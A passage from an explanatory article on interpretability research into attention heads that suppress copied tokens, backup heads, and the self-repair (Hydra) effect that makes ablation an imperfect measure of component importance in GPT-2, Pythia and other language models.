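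Some heads in other models have narrower roles. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) uses heads' weights to score how well they suppress particular kinds of token. In GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters), the highest score was 0.97 for suppressing copied names but only 0.29 for suppressing copied tokens in general. A head also scored 0.72 for lowering the prediction of a country's capital when it attends to the country's name. This isn't copy suppression, since the capital need not have appeared in the text. The scores for copied names and tokens correlated at about 0.7 with the heads' outputs in context, so weights are a useful but imperfect guide to behaviour.

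A prompt's subject matter can also change a head's role. Campregher and colleagues found that each important head in GPT-2 Small consistently favoured either the copied answer or the true one, though how strongly depended on the type of answer. In Pythia 6.9B, heads 18.10 and 24.5 favoured the copied answer for some types and the true one for others. Their average effect across all prompts was close to zero, so a search based on averages would have missed them.

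In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) followed Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters through training on 300 billion tokens. Name movers appeared after roughly 2 to 8 billion tokens at every size that learned the drink task. Copy-suppressing heads appeared over the same period, but they varied more between models in how fast they developed and how strong they became. They helped with the task, as head 8.9 does in Pythia 160M.

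A head counted as copy-suppressing in that study if it affected the task and scored above 10% on the measure where head 10.7 scored 76.9%. That threshold is low, given how well other late heads in GPT-2 Small did on parts of the same measure. The timing results therefore cover a more loosely defined group of heads than the detailed account of head 10.7 does.

### Why lowering a likely word can reduce the loss

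A model trained to predict text can sometimes do better by lowering the logit of its own top prediction. In an invented example, the logits before head 10.7 acts are 3 for "love", 2 for "war" and 1 for everything else pooled into a single option. The head then subtracts 2 from the logit for "love".

| | "love" | "war" | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit before | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Probability before | 67% | 24% | 9% |
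| Logit after | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Probability after | 21% | 58% | 21% |
| Loss before, if this comes next | 0.41 | 1.41 | 2.41 |
| Loss after, if this comes next | 1.55 | 0.55 | 1.55 |

If "war" comes next, the subtraction saves about 0.86 nats. It saves the same amount if the next word is something else, because every option except "love" gains probability in the same proportion. If "love" comes next, the subtraction costs about 1.14 nats. Let q be how often "love" is really the next word in situations like this one. The subtraction pays when

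1.14 · q < 0.86 · (1 − q)

which holds when q is below about 43%. The model had given "love" a probability of 67%, so its prediction must be a good deal too confident before a subtraction of this size is worthwhile.

A smaller subtraction needs less overconfidence. If p is the model's probability for the copied word and s is the amount subtracted from its logit, the average change in loss is

change in loss = q · s + ln(1 − p + p · e^(−s))

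If we subtract 1 instead of 2 in the example, suppression lowers the average loss whenever q is below about 55%. As s approaches zero, this threshold approaches p, or 67%. So a small enough amount of suppression lowers the average loss whenever the copied word is right less often than the model predicts, and no amount does when the prediction is well calibrated. The best amount brings the model's probability down to q, so subtracting 2 is ideal if "love" is right 21% of the time.

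The formula also shows how a head can be useful on average and still make many individual predictions worse. At q = 40%, subtracting 2 worsens four predictions in ten but slightly lowers the average loss. In the drink sentences, the copied name is always correct, so q is 100% and every subtraction raises the loss.

### Entropy and calibration

If head 10.7 corrects overconfident copying, it should raise the entropy of the model's predictions, meaning that the model spreads its probability more widely over the possible next tokens. In the example above, the head raises entropy from 0.83 to 0.98 nats. McDougall and colleagues measured each head's effect on entropy in GPT-2 Small by comparing the final prediction with and without that head's output. Most heads reduce entropy, but head 10.7 increases it more clearly than any other head, and head 11.10 also increases it.

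A less concentrated prediction isn't necessarily better, so they also measured calibration. A model is well calibrated if the tokens it gives a 70% probability are correct 70% of the time. They compared GPT-2 Small's accuracy with its predicted probabilities and summarised the gap in a score that is 0 for perfect calibration and 1 for a model that is always certain. Head 10.7 and the other negative heads reduce this score, while most heads increase it.

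McDougall and colleagues write that removing head 10.7 shifts the model from overconfident to underconfident, which doesn't fit the other statements about this result. Removing a head that reduces overconfidence should make the model more overconfident, so the sentence probably has the direction reversed. The measurements for individual heads agree with the entropy result and with the effect expected from the mechanism.

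### Why such heads might form

Training may produce negative heads because they improve calibration, or the improvement may only be a side effect. McDougall and colleagues suggest three possible origins for these heads and describe all three as speculative.

The overconfidence theory builds on Wang and colleagues' suggestion that negative heads hedge against mistakes, and applies it to predictions that are already nearly certain. The entropy and calibration results fit this theory, but they would also appear if the heads had formed for another reason, because suppressing copies that are usually wrong reduces overconfidence anyway. Suppression can also help when the model is less certain, as in the 67% example. McDougall and colleagues propose testing the theory more directly by examining the predictions that a negative head improves most while it is forming, and checking whether the wrong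 word already had an extremely high probability.

Another possibility is that the heads form to correct naive copying. Most words are more likely to appear in a text once they have appeared before, so a model can reduce its loss early in training by raising the logit of every word already in the text. That rule can cause errors such as predicting "love" after "love and", which a later head could learn to correct. If so, copying should develop before suppression or alongside it.

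The checkpoints of Pythia 160M, in which Dahiya and Blondin found that copying appeared before suppression, fit that prediction. Between training steps 2,000 and 3,000, the attention that head 8.9 gave the second mention of the repeated name rose to 85%. Over the same steps, the head's direct effect on the name's logit went from −0.03 to −1.34, and it reached −6.22 by the end of training. Each step covers about 2.1 million tokens, so the head became active between roughly 4 and 6 billion tokens into training, within the period that Tigges and colleagues report.

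The order was similar in two separately trained GPT-2 models from Stanford. At step 1,500, replacing the first MLP layer's output with its output from a prompt without the repetition strengthened the models' preference for the correct name, so information about the repeated name was already weakening that preference. Altering the heads that would later suppress the repeated name had almost no effect at that step, but by the end of training it reduced the preference considerably.

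This is the best evidence for any of the three theories, but it shows only the order of events. Dahiya and Blondin point out that suppression might become useful only once copying exists, or that the training data might produce the same order for other reasons. Their search also covered only heads that help with the drink task, so the result may not apply to a general copy suppressor like head 10.7.

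The remaining theory is that negative heads form to cancel unwanted repetition caused by tied embeddings. GPT-2's embeddings are tied, meaning that it uses one matrix both to represent tokens and to compute logits. Because a vector's dot product with itself is large, the embedding of "and", left in the residual stream, directly raises the logit of another "and". The strongest negative heads that McDougall and colleagues found were in GPT-2 Small and the Stanford models, all of which have tied embeddings. However, the Pythia models use separate matrices and still develop suppressing heads, so tied embeddings can't be the only cause, though they may make the heads stronger.

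All three theories can explain why head 10.7 leaves many function words unsuppressed, so this observation doesn't show which theory is right. Words like "of" tend to have short unembedding vectors in GPT-2 Small, so the model is less likely to predict them with excessive confidence, and their embeddings do little to raise their own logits. Seeing "of" once is also little help in predicting whether it will appear again, so there is no reason for a model to copy it naively.

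The theories are also compatible, since naive copying is one way for a model to become overconfident, and tied embeddings are one source of naive copying. They leave unexplained why training adds a head to subtract these predictions instead of making the copying weaker. Perhaps this is because copying is useful in most contexts, and a late head, unlike any single copier, can respond to the combined output of all the earlier copiers.

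Even a full account of how head 10.7 first formed might not explain what it does now, because its suppression of word variants could have developed later, as McDougall and colleagues note. Dahiya and Blondin suggest testing the naive-copying theory directly by changing the training data, or intervening during training to alter how copying develops, and then measuring whether suppression changes too.

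## The Hydra effect: what happens when part of a model is removed

Head 10.7 suppresses what earlier heads predict, so removing those heads should change what it writes. Wang and colleagues saw such a change in GPT-2 Small before anyone had described copy suppression. They ablated all three name movers, the heads that copy "Mary" to the output in the drink sentence, to check whether they had missed any others. The logit difference fell by only about 5%.

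### Backup name movers

Wang and colleagues then repeated path patching with the name movers still ablated. Heads that had slightly favoured the correct name before the ablation now contributed most to the logit difference. The researchers took the eight heads with the largest effects, leaving out any that already belonged to another group, and named them backup name movers.

These heads share a name but behave differently in the undamaged model. Four of them (9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10) behave much like name movers. Heads 10.2 and 11.9 attend equally to "Mary" and "John" and copy both, while 9.7 and 11.2 attend mainly to "John".

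The negative heads changed too. They reduced the logit difference less, and head 10.7 began to increase it. Copy suppression predicts weaker suppression here, since the heads have less to suppress once the name movers are gone. The rest of the model therefore offset the loss partly by adding more to the logit difference and partly by subtracting less from it.

Other parts of the circuit have no such protection. Removing the four S-inhibition heads nearly wiped out the isolated circuit's logit difference.

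Wang and colleagues guessed that GPT-2 had learned to compensate because it was trained with dropout. McGrath and colleagues found the same kind of compensation in a Chinchilla model trained without dropout, so compensation doesn't require it.

### Removing whole layers from a 7-billion-parameter model

McGrath and colleagues used 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". They removed one attention or MLP layer at a time by resample ablation and tracked the logit of the token the intact model ranked first. They then compared each layer's direct effect on that logit with its total effect.

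They expected the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect, because an ablation removes what a layer writes and may also disrupt the layers after it. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller.

To find out why, they measured every later layer's direct effect before and after each ablation. When they removed attention layer 18 on one prompt, attention layer 20 contributed far more to the top token than before, while the other attention layers hardly changed. They called this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when one is cut off. They acknowledge that the comparison is loose, because sometimes only one head grows in importance and the model usually still performs worse.

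In the intact model, many late MLP layers lower the top token's logit. When McGrath and colleagues removed an attention layer that promoted the token, these MLP layers lowered its logit less.

The paper represents the two responses with toy functions. Let u be the input, let an earlier component write x = u, and let a later component add f, so that the output is x + f. In erasure, f is always −x. In self-repair, f is 0 as long as x equals u, and becomes u if anything changes x. With u = 3, the results are:

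| Case | Earlier component | Later component | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure, ordinary run | 3 | −3 | 0 |
| Erasure, earlier component removed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Self-repair, ordinary run | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Self-repair, earlier component removed | 0 | 3 | 3 |

In both cases, the earlier component has a direct effect of 3 and a total effect of zero, and removing it raises the later component's contribution by 3. The cases can be told apart only in the ordinary run, before the ablation, where the erasing component is already subtracting and the self-repairing one is doing nothing. Researchers usually call both "self-repair" because both hide the effect of the removal, and the rest of this section does the same.

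McGrath and colleagues then measured the response across all the prompts. For each ablation, they added up the changes in later layers:

compensatory effect = Σ over later layers (direct effect after ablation − direct effect before)

They fitted a straight line relating this quantity to the direct effect of the removed layer. The fit was poor for early layers and for the last few, which have little after them to respond. It was best at layer 23 of 32, where the line accounted for 92% of the variance.

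That figure measures how predictably later layers respond, not how much of the lost logit they restore. If they always restored exactly half, the line would still explain 100% of the variance. The slope of the line, which gives the fraction restored, was below one for every layer past layer 13. In the middle layers, the response restored about 70% of the lost logit, so an ablation there that removed 2.0 logits of direct effect would lower the final logit by about 0.6.

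After ablations in earlier layers, attention layers did much of the compensating, but at layer 23 almost all of the response came from MLP layers subtracting less. The paper's best-known number for the Hydra effect comes from layer 23, where later attention layers did very little to replace the missing one.

### Removing single heads on ordinary text

Removing a whole layer is a drastic intervention, and factual prompts are a narrow kind of text. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed one attention head at a time and tested models on The Pile, the large mixed collection of text used to train the Pythia models. They tracked the logit of the token that really came next, and defined self-repair as

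self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect

In the paper's example, a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit. Resample ablation replaces the head's output with its output on unrelated text, which adds roughly nothing, so the head's direct effect changes by −0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. The table compares this case with other possible outcomes for the same head.

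| Change in logit | Self-repair | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0 | No repair |
| −0.2 | 0.3 | Partial repair (Rushing and Nanda's example) |
| 0 | 0.5 | Complete repair |
| +0.1 | 0.6 | Excessive repair, so the ablation improves the prediction |
| −0.7 | −0.2 | No repair, and later components also do worse |

Rushing and Nanda call the last case downstream breakage and don't count it as self-repair. Ablating a head that lowers the correct token's logit should instead raise that logit, and self-repair makes the rise smaller.

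In a test on a million tokens of The Pile, Pythia 1B partly compensated for the removal of many of its heads. Other models, including GPT-2 and Llama models, did the same for many later-layer heads on the 2% of tokens where each head had the largest direct effect. Pythia 1B showed some repair even when the removed head was in its last layer. It runs attention and MLP layers in parallel, so no head or MLP layer comes after these heads, and only the final normalisation step can compensate for their removal.

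Averages hide how much self-repair varies between tokens. Rushing and Nanda plotted individual tokens for several heads in Pythia 410M. For two heads that were repaired on average, the results were widely scattered, and the logit fell much more than expected on some tokens and rose on others. Another head, 20.14, often had a large direct effect, but the size of that effect poorly predicted how much the logit changed when the head was removed. McGrath and colleagues had found similarly weak relationships for whole layers. Rushing and Nanda had suspected that removing a whole layer was the cause, but the result for single heads counts against that explanation.

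The 70% figure from Chinchilla therefore doesn't carry over to individual heads. Rushing and Nanda reject any rule that late heads are "self-repaired by 70%". They also avoid summarising repair as a share of the direct effect, because that ratio becomes extreme when the direct effect is close to zero.

On more general text, the backup name movers sometimes copy names even in an undamaged model. They therefore don't work only after a failure, although they appear to on the drink sentences.

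Both studies measure repair only in what components write directly to a logit. A head can also affect the output by passing information to later heads, and this measure doesn't show whether anything replaces that information when the head is removed. Rushing and Nanda note informally that induction heads and the previous-token heads that feed them don't seem to be repaired.

### Repair in smaller and larger models

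Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, compared self-repair across six Pythia models on the Mary-and-John task. Removing the same number of heads would damage some models more than others, so they adjusted the ablation in each model to remove roughly 0.8 logits of direct effect from the heads that retrieve names. The intact models had logit differences of about 4 to 5. The results for 2,000 sentences were:

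| Pythia model | Direct effect removed | Fall in logit difference | Share repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 108% |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | 128% |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | −0.03 | 104% |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 46% |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 32% |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 32% |

The three smallest models favoured the correct name slightly more after losing part of the mechanism that retrieves it, which is why their falls are negative. In the three largest, the preference for the correct name fell by more than half of what the ablation removed. The contrast was similar with a smaller ablation of 0.5 logits, where the 410M model repaired slightly more than the whole loss and the 12B model repaired about a quarter of it.

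Large models can still compensate for ablation despite these results. When Gupta and colleagues held the most responsive heads in the 12B model at their ordinary outputs, so that they couldn't react to the ablation, the fall in the logit difference grew from 0.58 to 0.88. Those heads had therefore been preventing a good deal of damage, although the changes in all the attention heads outside the ablated and copy-suppressing groups added up to only 0.07 logits. Gupta and colleagues suggest that opposing changes partly cancel in larger models, but they haven't tested this.

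Model size alone does not determine the amount of repair either. Pythia 6.9B repaired about a third of the loss here, while the Chinchilla model of similar size restored about 70% in its middle layers. The experiments differ in task, in the kind of ablation and in whether they removed heads or layers, and any of these differences could contribute to the gap.

Models also compensate for damage milder than deletion. Gupta and colleagues rounded the weights of ten heads in Pythia 410M to 4 bits, using deliberately poor settings. The heads kept working but lost 1.70 logits of direct effect, while the model's logit difference fell by only 0.54. With better settings, the share of the loss that reached the output rose from 55% in the smallest model to 91% in the largest. Good tolerance of compression in a small model is therefore weak evidence that a larger one will tolerate it well.

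### Removing groups of heads

Single ablations can't show how the effect of one group of heads depends on another. Erramilli, whose study is from August 2026, measured this for the name movers, backup name movers and negative heads of GPT-2 Small by removing them separately and together. For groups A and B, let D be the fall in the logit difference after an ablation. Their interaction is

I(A, B) = D(A and B) − D(A) − D(B)

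On one sentence template, removing the name movers lowered the logit difference by 0.46, and removing the backups lowered it by 0.35. If these effects simply added, removing both would lower it by 0.81. Removing both lowered it by 1.87, and the excess of about 1.06 is the interaction. The backups therefore matter much more when the name movers are missing.

The interaction between the name movers and the negative heads is larger still. It averages 1.83 logits over eight kinds of prompt, about 0.75 more than the interaction between the name movers and the backups. The ordering was the same for all eight, with both mean ablation and zero ablation.

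The same experiment shows how much the measured importance of the name movers depends on the negative heads. Removing the name movers lowers the logit difference by 0.30 in the intact model, but by 2.13 if the negative heads are already gone. Erramilli's zero-ablation results even imply that removing the name movers from the intact model *raises* the logit difference by about 0.1, which makes the three heads that do most to write the correct answer look slightly harmful.

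Erramilli also tested whether these interactions help predict the effects of ablations not used to fit the formula. A formula that gave each group a separate effect explained 75% of the variance across 239 combinations of removed heads. Adding a term for the interaction between name movers and negative heads raised this to 89%, while a term for name movers and backups raised it only to 77%. Backups matter most when all the name movers are removed, which is only part of the range tested.

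This prediction test used only one template and only mean ablation. The interactions are between whole groups, so they don't identify which individual heads affect each other. Interactions between pairs of groups also don't fully account for the effect of removing all three groups, leaving 0.32 logits unexplained under mean ablation and 0.60 under zero ablation.

### Ablation as a measure of importance

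Researchers often ablate a component to find out how much a model depends on it. Because of self-repair, a small effect has at least two explanations: the component does little, or it does a lot and something else offsets its loss. Rushing and Nanda point out that it is then unclear what a component's "true effect" would be. If a head writes 0.5 logits and removing it changes nothing, it is accurate to say both that its direct effect in the intact model is 0.5 logits and that the total effect of removing it is zero.

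The problem is most serious for automated methods that remove components one by one and keep those with large effects. McGrath and colleagues were trying to build such a method when they found the Hydra effect. They point out that repair is usually incomplete, so some of the effect can still be detected. Rushing and Nanda add that a few components tend to matter far more than the rest, so even a large reduction in their measured effects may not change which ones stand out. Components with effects near the cutoff are more likely to be misclassified.

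This reassurance is weaker for narrow tasks. Rushing and Nanda warned that repair could be complete or excessive on some of them, and the smaller Pythia models now provide examples. Much circuit research uses small models and narrow tasks, where ablation seems to reveal the least about what a component does.

A circuit can come close to the model's score while leaving out its backup and negative heads. Wang and colleagues built a simpler circuit of this kind, and its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, while their own 26-head circuit was 0.46 away. They therefore added a stricter test, called completeness, which removes the same heads from the circuit and the full model and checks that both change by similar amounts. There are too many possible sets of heads to try them all, so they tried random sets, whole groups of heads, and sets found by searching for disagreement between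 the circuit and the model. Their circuit did well on the first two. The search found sets for which the circuit and the model differed by up to 3.09 logits, or 87% of the original logit difference, so even this closely studied circuit is incomplete.

A more direct way to find backups is to remove the main components first and then ablate the others. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranks heads by the effect of this second ablation. In GPT-2 Small, it recovered the known backup name movers with an AUC of 0.94. A randomly chosen backup head ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Removing random heads instead of the main components, with similar damage to the model, gave an AUC of only 0.43, so the ranking depends on which heads are removed and not just on the amount of damage. The method works only if researchers already know the main components.

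Activation patching, in which researchers replace a component's output with its output from another prompt, has the same difficulty. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show that the effect usually credited to one component also includes interactions, which depend on the state of other components. These interactions grow as the replacement moves further from the original output, and ranking components one at a time can miss mechanisms that only appear when several change together. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) concludes that patching a single site can't in general predict what a head will do once another part of the circuit has changed. Both papers in effect recommend testing components together before making claims about their combined behavior.

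The kind of ablation matters as well. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied neurons in four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, using pairs of statements that differ only in whether the stated fact is true. They place every ablation on a scale where +1 is a neuron's ordinary activity, −1 is its activity on the opposite statement, and 0 is halfway between, where the neuron carries no information about which statement the model read. Setting the activity to v gives a dose of

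λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

where m is the midpoint and Δ is the activity on the opposite statement minus the ordinary activity. Suppose a neuron has an activity of 3 on a true statement and 1 on the false version. Then m is 2 and Δ is −2, so setting the neuron to zero gives a dose of −2. Instead of removing the neuron's signal, zero ablation has reversed it and made it twice as strong as the signal from the false statement itself.

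Mean ablation gives an average dose close to 0, but it can give a large dose for pairs of statements on which the neuron's activity barely differs. With resample ablation, the dose depends on which replacement prompt the researcher draws. Two studies can therefore remove the same component and measure different amounts of self-repair because they disturbed it by different amounts. Rushing and Nanda suggest avoiding zero ablation, holding the final normalisation factor fixed, or patching particular paths instead of whole components. These precautions make the disturbance smaller or more specific, but they don't stop later components from responding to it.

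## How self-repair works and how much of it is inhibition

At least four mechanisms can make the rest of a model offset an ablation. Some attention heads and neurons normally subtract from a logit, and subtract less when the component they respond to is ablated. Backup heads attend less to a name once the name mover heads have copied it, and more when those heads are ablated. In all these cases, the ablation removes some inhibition. The final normalisation step also scales up whatever remains after the ablation, but this isn't inhibition in any useful sense.

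### Suppressing heads with less to suppress

On the drink sentences, ablating the name movers leaves the negative heads with less to suppress. To find out how much of the self-repair on this task comes from negative heads, McDougall and colleagues ablated the name movers and compared what each later component contributed to the logit difference before the ablation (x) and after it (y). The share that component c accounts for is

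share of c = (y_c − x_c) / Σ over later components i of (y_i − x_i)

As an invented example, suppose the two negative heads go from −2.00 to −1.22, a gain of 0.78, while all the later components together gain 2.00. The negative heads then account for 39% of the total gain, the share McDougall and colleagues measured for heads 10.7 and 11.10 together. The formula divides by the total compensation, not the loss, so the 39% doesn't measure how much of the damage these heads undo.

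Almost all of that 39% seems to be copy suppression. McDougall and colleagues replaced the name-mover output that reaches the negative heads with output from a sentence containing three unrelated names. The heads then attended about equally to "Mary" and the first "John": the attention differed by 0.08 for head 10.7 and 0.0006 for head 11.10. So on these sentences, the name movers control which name the negative heads suppress.

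The negative heads also compensate for each other, and this self-repair adds inhibition. Once head 10.7 has suppressed a prediction, head 11.10 has less of it left to suppress. On ordinary text, McDougall and colleagues ablated the paths from head 10.7 through later components but kept its direct effect on the logits. This raised the loss about twice as much as when they also kept the path to head 11.10, presumably because head 11.10 was suppressing tokens that head 10.7 had already suppressed.

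### Neurons that stop erasing

Rushing and Nanda explain erasure with a simple case. An early component P adds x to a token's logit, and a later component N responds to P by subtracting 0.7x, which leaves 0.3x. Ablating P removes its direct effect of x. If this also brings N's output to zero, the logit falls by only 0.3x, so the self-repair is 0.7x.

This works only if N responds to P. If some earlier component drives both, N still subtracts 0.7x after P is removed, and the logit falls by the full x. Rushing and Nanda don't count that as erasure. N's negative direct effect is the same in both cases, so telling the cases apart requires intervening on P.

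McGrath and colleagues had found erasure in whole MLP layers, and Rushing and Nanda traced it to individual neurons. In Pythia 160M, they ablated head 10.11, which comes just before the last MLP layer, and found the neuron in that layer that did most to repair each prediction. On most of the tokens, that neuron had been lowering the correct token's logit and lowered it less after the ablation. The layer as a whole nearly always raised the logit, so the erasure would not have been visible in its total output.

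A few neurons can account for much of this repair. In Llama 7B, Rushing and Nanda ablated head 30.8 and looked at the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. On over 40% of these tokens, a single neuron out of 11,008 in the last MLP layer made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect. The neurons responsible vary with the text. In Pythia 160M, no neuron was among the ten largest contributors to repair on more than 16% of the tokens where head 10.11 was repaired most. Rushing and Nanda suggest that different neurons erase different kinds of prediction.

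These figures make the repair look more concentrated in a few neurons than it is. Picking the largest of 11,008 changes on each token is bound to give a large number, and Rushing and Nanda suspect that about 40% of the neurons in such layers change a little, with some of the changes cancelling out. The top few neurons can therefore appear to repair more than the whole layer does. In Llama 7B, only the top repairing neuron typically had a negative direct effect before the ablation, whereas most of the top repairing neurons did in the three smaller models they examined. Released erasure may therefore explain less of the neuron-level repair in Llama 7B.

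### Backup heads and names already copied

Backup name movers don't write against "Mary" in the intact model. *Conditional Co-Ablation* reports that the eight known backups in GPT-2 Small together added 0.57 to the logit difference before the name movers were zero-ablated and 1.68 afterwards. The overall logit difference fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. When the researchers then held the backups at their ordinary outputs to stop them responding, the logit difference fell by a further 0.57. This is about half of the 1.11 increase in the backups' own contribution, so other components probably offset some of this second intervention too.

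The name movers seem to inhibit the backup heads through attention. McDougall and colleagues tested this on the model's weights, using the 141 names that are single tokens in GPT-2 Small's vocabulary. For each name, they combined a name mover's OV matrix, which determines what the head writes after attending to the name, with a later head's QK matrix, which determines where that head attends. They then ranked the attention scores for all the names. Negative heads attend more to a name that a name mover has copied, while backup heads attend less to it. Because backup heads raise the logit of whichever name they attend to, removing the name movers lets the backup heads attend to "Mary" and copy it.

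This is inhibition through the queries, like the S-inhibition heads' effect on the name movers. The test uses attention scores before the softmax, so the lower score isn't just a result of attention increasing at other positions.

The signal that inhibits the backup heads isn't mainly the prediction of "Mary". A name mover's output has a part along the "Mary" unembedding vector, which raises the "Mary" logit, and a perpendicular part, which doesn't. McDougall and colleagues removed the first part from later heads' query inputs, holding the normalisation fixed. This hardly changed most backup heads' contributions to the logit difference.

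They also added scaled copies of head 9.9's output to the queries of the later heads. Adding only the "Mary" part made the negative heads attend more to "Mary", as copy suppression predicts, but didn't produce the expected drop in the backups' attention. Unlike heads that respond to the prediction alone, the backups must therefore depend on something in the perpendicular part, but McDougall and colleagues don't identify what it represents. Even for head 10.7, the perpendicular part influenced the choice between the two names slightly more than the "Mary" part did.

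### Rescaling by the final normalisation

Before computing the logits, a model divides the last residual-stream vector by a number proportional to the vector's length. Ablating a head usually shortens the vector, because a head that helps predict a token tends to write in the same direction as other components that predict it. The model then divides by a smaller number, which increases the effect of the remaining components on the logits.

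Rushing and Nanda derive the size of this effect for a head with no attention or MLP layers after it. If S is the normalisation factor before the ablation and S′ is the factor afterwards, then

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · (change in the head's direct effect)

The logit is measured relative to the average over the vocabulary. Suppose the correct token's logit is 12, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is +0.24 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.27 instead of 0.50. If S/S′ were 1.05, the logit would rise by about 0.08. A 2% change in scale hides nearly half of this head's contribution because it applies to the whole logit, which is much larger than what one head adds.

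Rushing and Nanda tested head 11.2 in Pythia 160M, again on the 2% of tokens where the head's direct effect was largest. The ratio exceeded 1 on 90.66% of these tokens with resample ablation, 98.75% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. For another head in the model's last layer, zero ablation sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head had been helping to predict that token.

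Across several models and many layers, rescaling made up for roughly 30% of a head's direct effect on average. Rushing and Nanda measured the repair from rescaling on each token as a share of the direct effect, then capped each share between 0 and 100% because uncapped averages were too extreme to use. They point out that a 30% average could partly reflect rescaling that exceeds the whole direct effect in 30% of cases. Elsewhere they describe the same result as up to about 30% of self-repair, which is a different quantity. Rescaling therefore matters, but the figure is too rough for dividing self-repair into shares. It also can't be added to the 39% for negative heads, which is a share of the compensation on one task.

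The backups on the drink sentences depend less on rescaling. *Conditional Co-Ablation* fixed the normalisation at its ordinary values and found that removing the name movers still increased the effect of ablating the backups, by about 80% as much as when the normalisation could change. For other heads, the increase disappeared on average, so fixing the normalisation made the backups easier to identify.

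The normalisation divides every contribution by the same number, whatever token it favours, so any component that lengthens the vector reduces, in a loose sense, the effect of all the others. No component opposes another's output, so a head that looks repaired for this reason is not evidence of inhibition.

### A case for a single cause

Rushing and Nanda concluded in 2024 that self-repair probably has no single clear explanation, but Ahmad and colleagues argued in October 2026 that it does. In their account, later components in the intact model already counteract an earlier component's signal in proportion to its strength, and ablating the earlier component just removes that signal.

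They tested this on Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, which had to judge whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for slightly over half of the total effect on the answer. Ahmad and colleagues varied these core neurons' signal along their dose scale, from λ = +1 (ordinary activity) to λ = −1 (the activity on the opposite statement). They then measured how much later parts of the model contributed to the correct answer, and fitted a straight line:

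contribution = b + γ · λ

When γ is negative, the contribution rises as the core signal weakens, and Ahmad and colleagues call the component a counterweight. One Qwen neuron has a γ of −1.16. It contributes −2.95 in the ordinary run, about −1.79 (the value of b) when the core neurons carry no signal, and −0.63 when their signal is reversed. The neuron is active in all three cases, but opposes the correct answer less each time. Of 81 later directions tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative.

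They also varied the signal from name movers 9.6 and 9.9 in GPT-2 Small. The responses of seven of the ten later heads they tested fitted a line with a negative slope. Head 10.7's slope was −0.89, about seven times as steep as the next steepest. Even the remaining name mover, 10.0, had a slightly negative slope, so it partly acts as a backup for the other two.

Head 11.10's response to the name movers, which comes largely through head 10.7, didn't fit a line at first. When Ahmad and colleagues controlled head 10.7's signal as well as the name movers', the response became almost linear and nearly four times as steep. This fits McDougall and colleagues' finding that one negative head takes over suppression from the other.

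The result is good evidence that much of what looks like a reaction to damage is an ordinary dependence between components, but weaker evidence for a single mechanism. A negative slope means only that a component contributes more when the core signal weakens. Head 10.7 has a negative slope because it writes against the correct name. Several backup heads also have negative slopes, although the backups as a group favour the correct name in the intact model and are inhibited only through their attention. "Opposition" therefore covers both writing against an answer and being kept from supporting it.

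The straight line doesn't rule out switching either. Each point is an average over hundreds of prompts, so it could change smoothly even if components switched on at a different dose for each prompt. Ahmad and colleagues also found that curves predicted the doses left out of the fit better than straight lines did, though the curvature was small. They chose the 81 directions for outputs that promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity, so 52 negative slopes out of 68 isn't an estimate of how common counterweights are in general.

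Ahmad and colleagues found that rescaling accounted for at most 4.5% of the change in the three neurons they checked most closely. This is compatible with the 30% figure because they replaced the core signal with an opposing one instead of deleting it, and replacing it needn't shorten the residual-stream vector. They say that studies using deletion still need to control for normalisation.

The main known sources of repair on the drink sentences are the negative heads and the backup heads, and both involve inhibition. No comparable estimate exists for ordinary text, where rescaling and many small neuron changes also contribute.

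### Dropout and failures during training

These mechanisms explain how a model compensates but not why training produces them. Dropout favors models with spare components, but it isn't necessary for self-repair, since McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a Chinchilla model trained without it. Dropout could still strengthen self-repair in models such as GPT-2. Training otherwise identical models with and without dropout would show whether it does.

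McGrath and colleagues found the Hydra effect puzzling because nobody ablates a model's layers in normal use, so protecting against ablation seems to waste parameters. They conjecture that this protection might help during training. If weight updates occasionally break a component, acting as a natural form of dropout, a model with substitutes would lose less performance.

Several kinds of self-repair can be explained without failures during training. Copy suppression can reduce the loss on ordinary text by correcting overconfident copying, and compensation follows automatically when the copying stops. Rescaling follows from the normalisation step. Failures during training would be most useful for explaining the backup heads, which can do the same job as the name movers but mostly don't on these sentences.

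At least some of the compensation seems to develop during pretraining. Ahmad and colleagues found the same counterweights in the base versions of their four models. In Qwen and Mistral, the main ones restored about a quarter of the lost preference for the correct answer in the base model, but only roughly a tenth after instruction tuning. Tuning made the preference much stronger without strengthening the compensation to match.

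*Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) tracked two heads in the 14-million-parameter Pythia model that attend to the words needed to interpret an ambiguous word. At training step 2,000, ablating both heads did much more damage than ablating either alone. By the end of training, ablating head 3.2 alone did almost as much damage as ablating both. The heads are in the same layer, so neither can respond to the other's removal. Their early overlap is therefore redundancy rather than self-repair. Still, if training consistently favored heads that can substitute for each other, this overlap should have lasted. We can't tell from one pair of heads in a very small model how often such overlap disappears.

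### Layers that each reduce the remaining error

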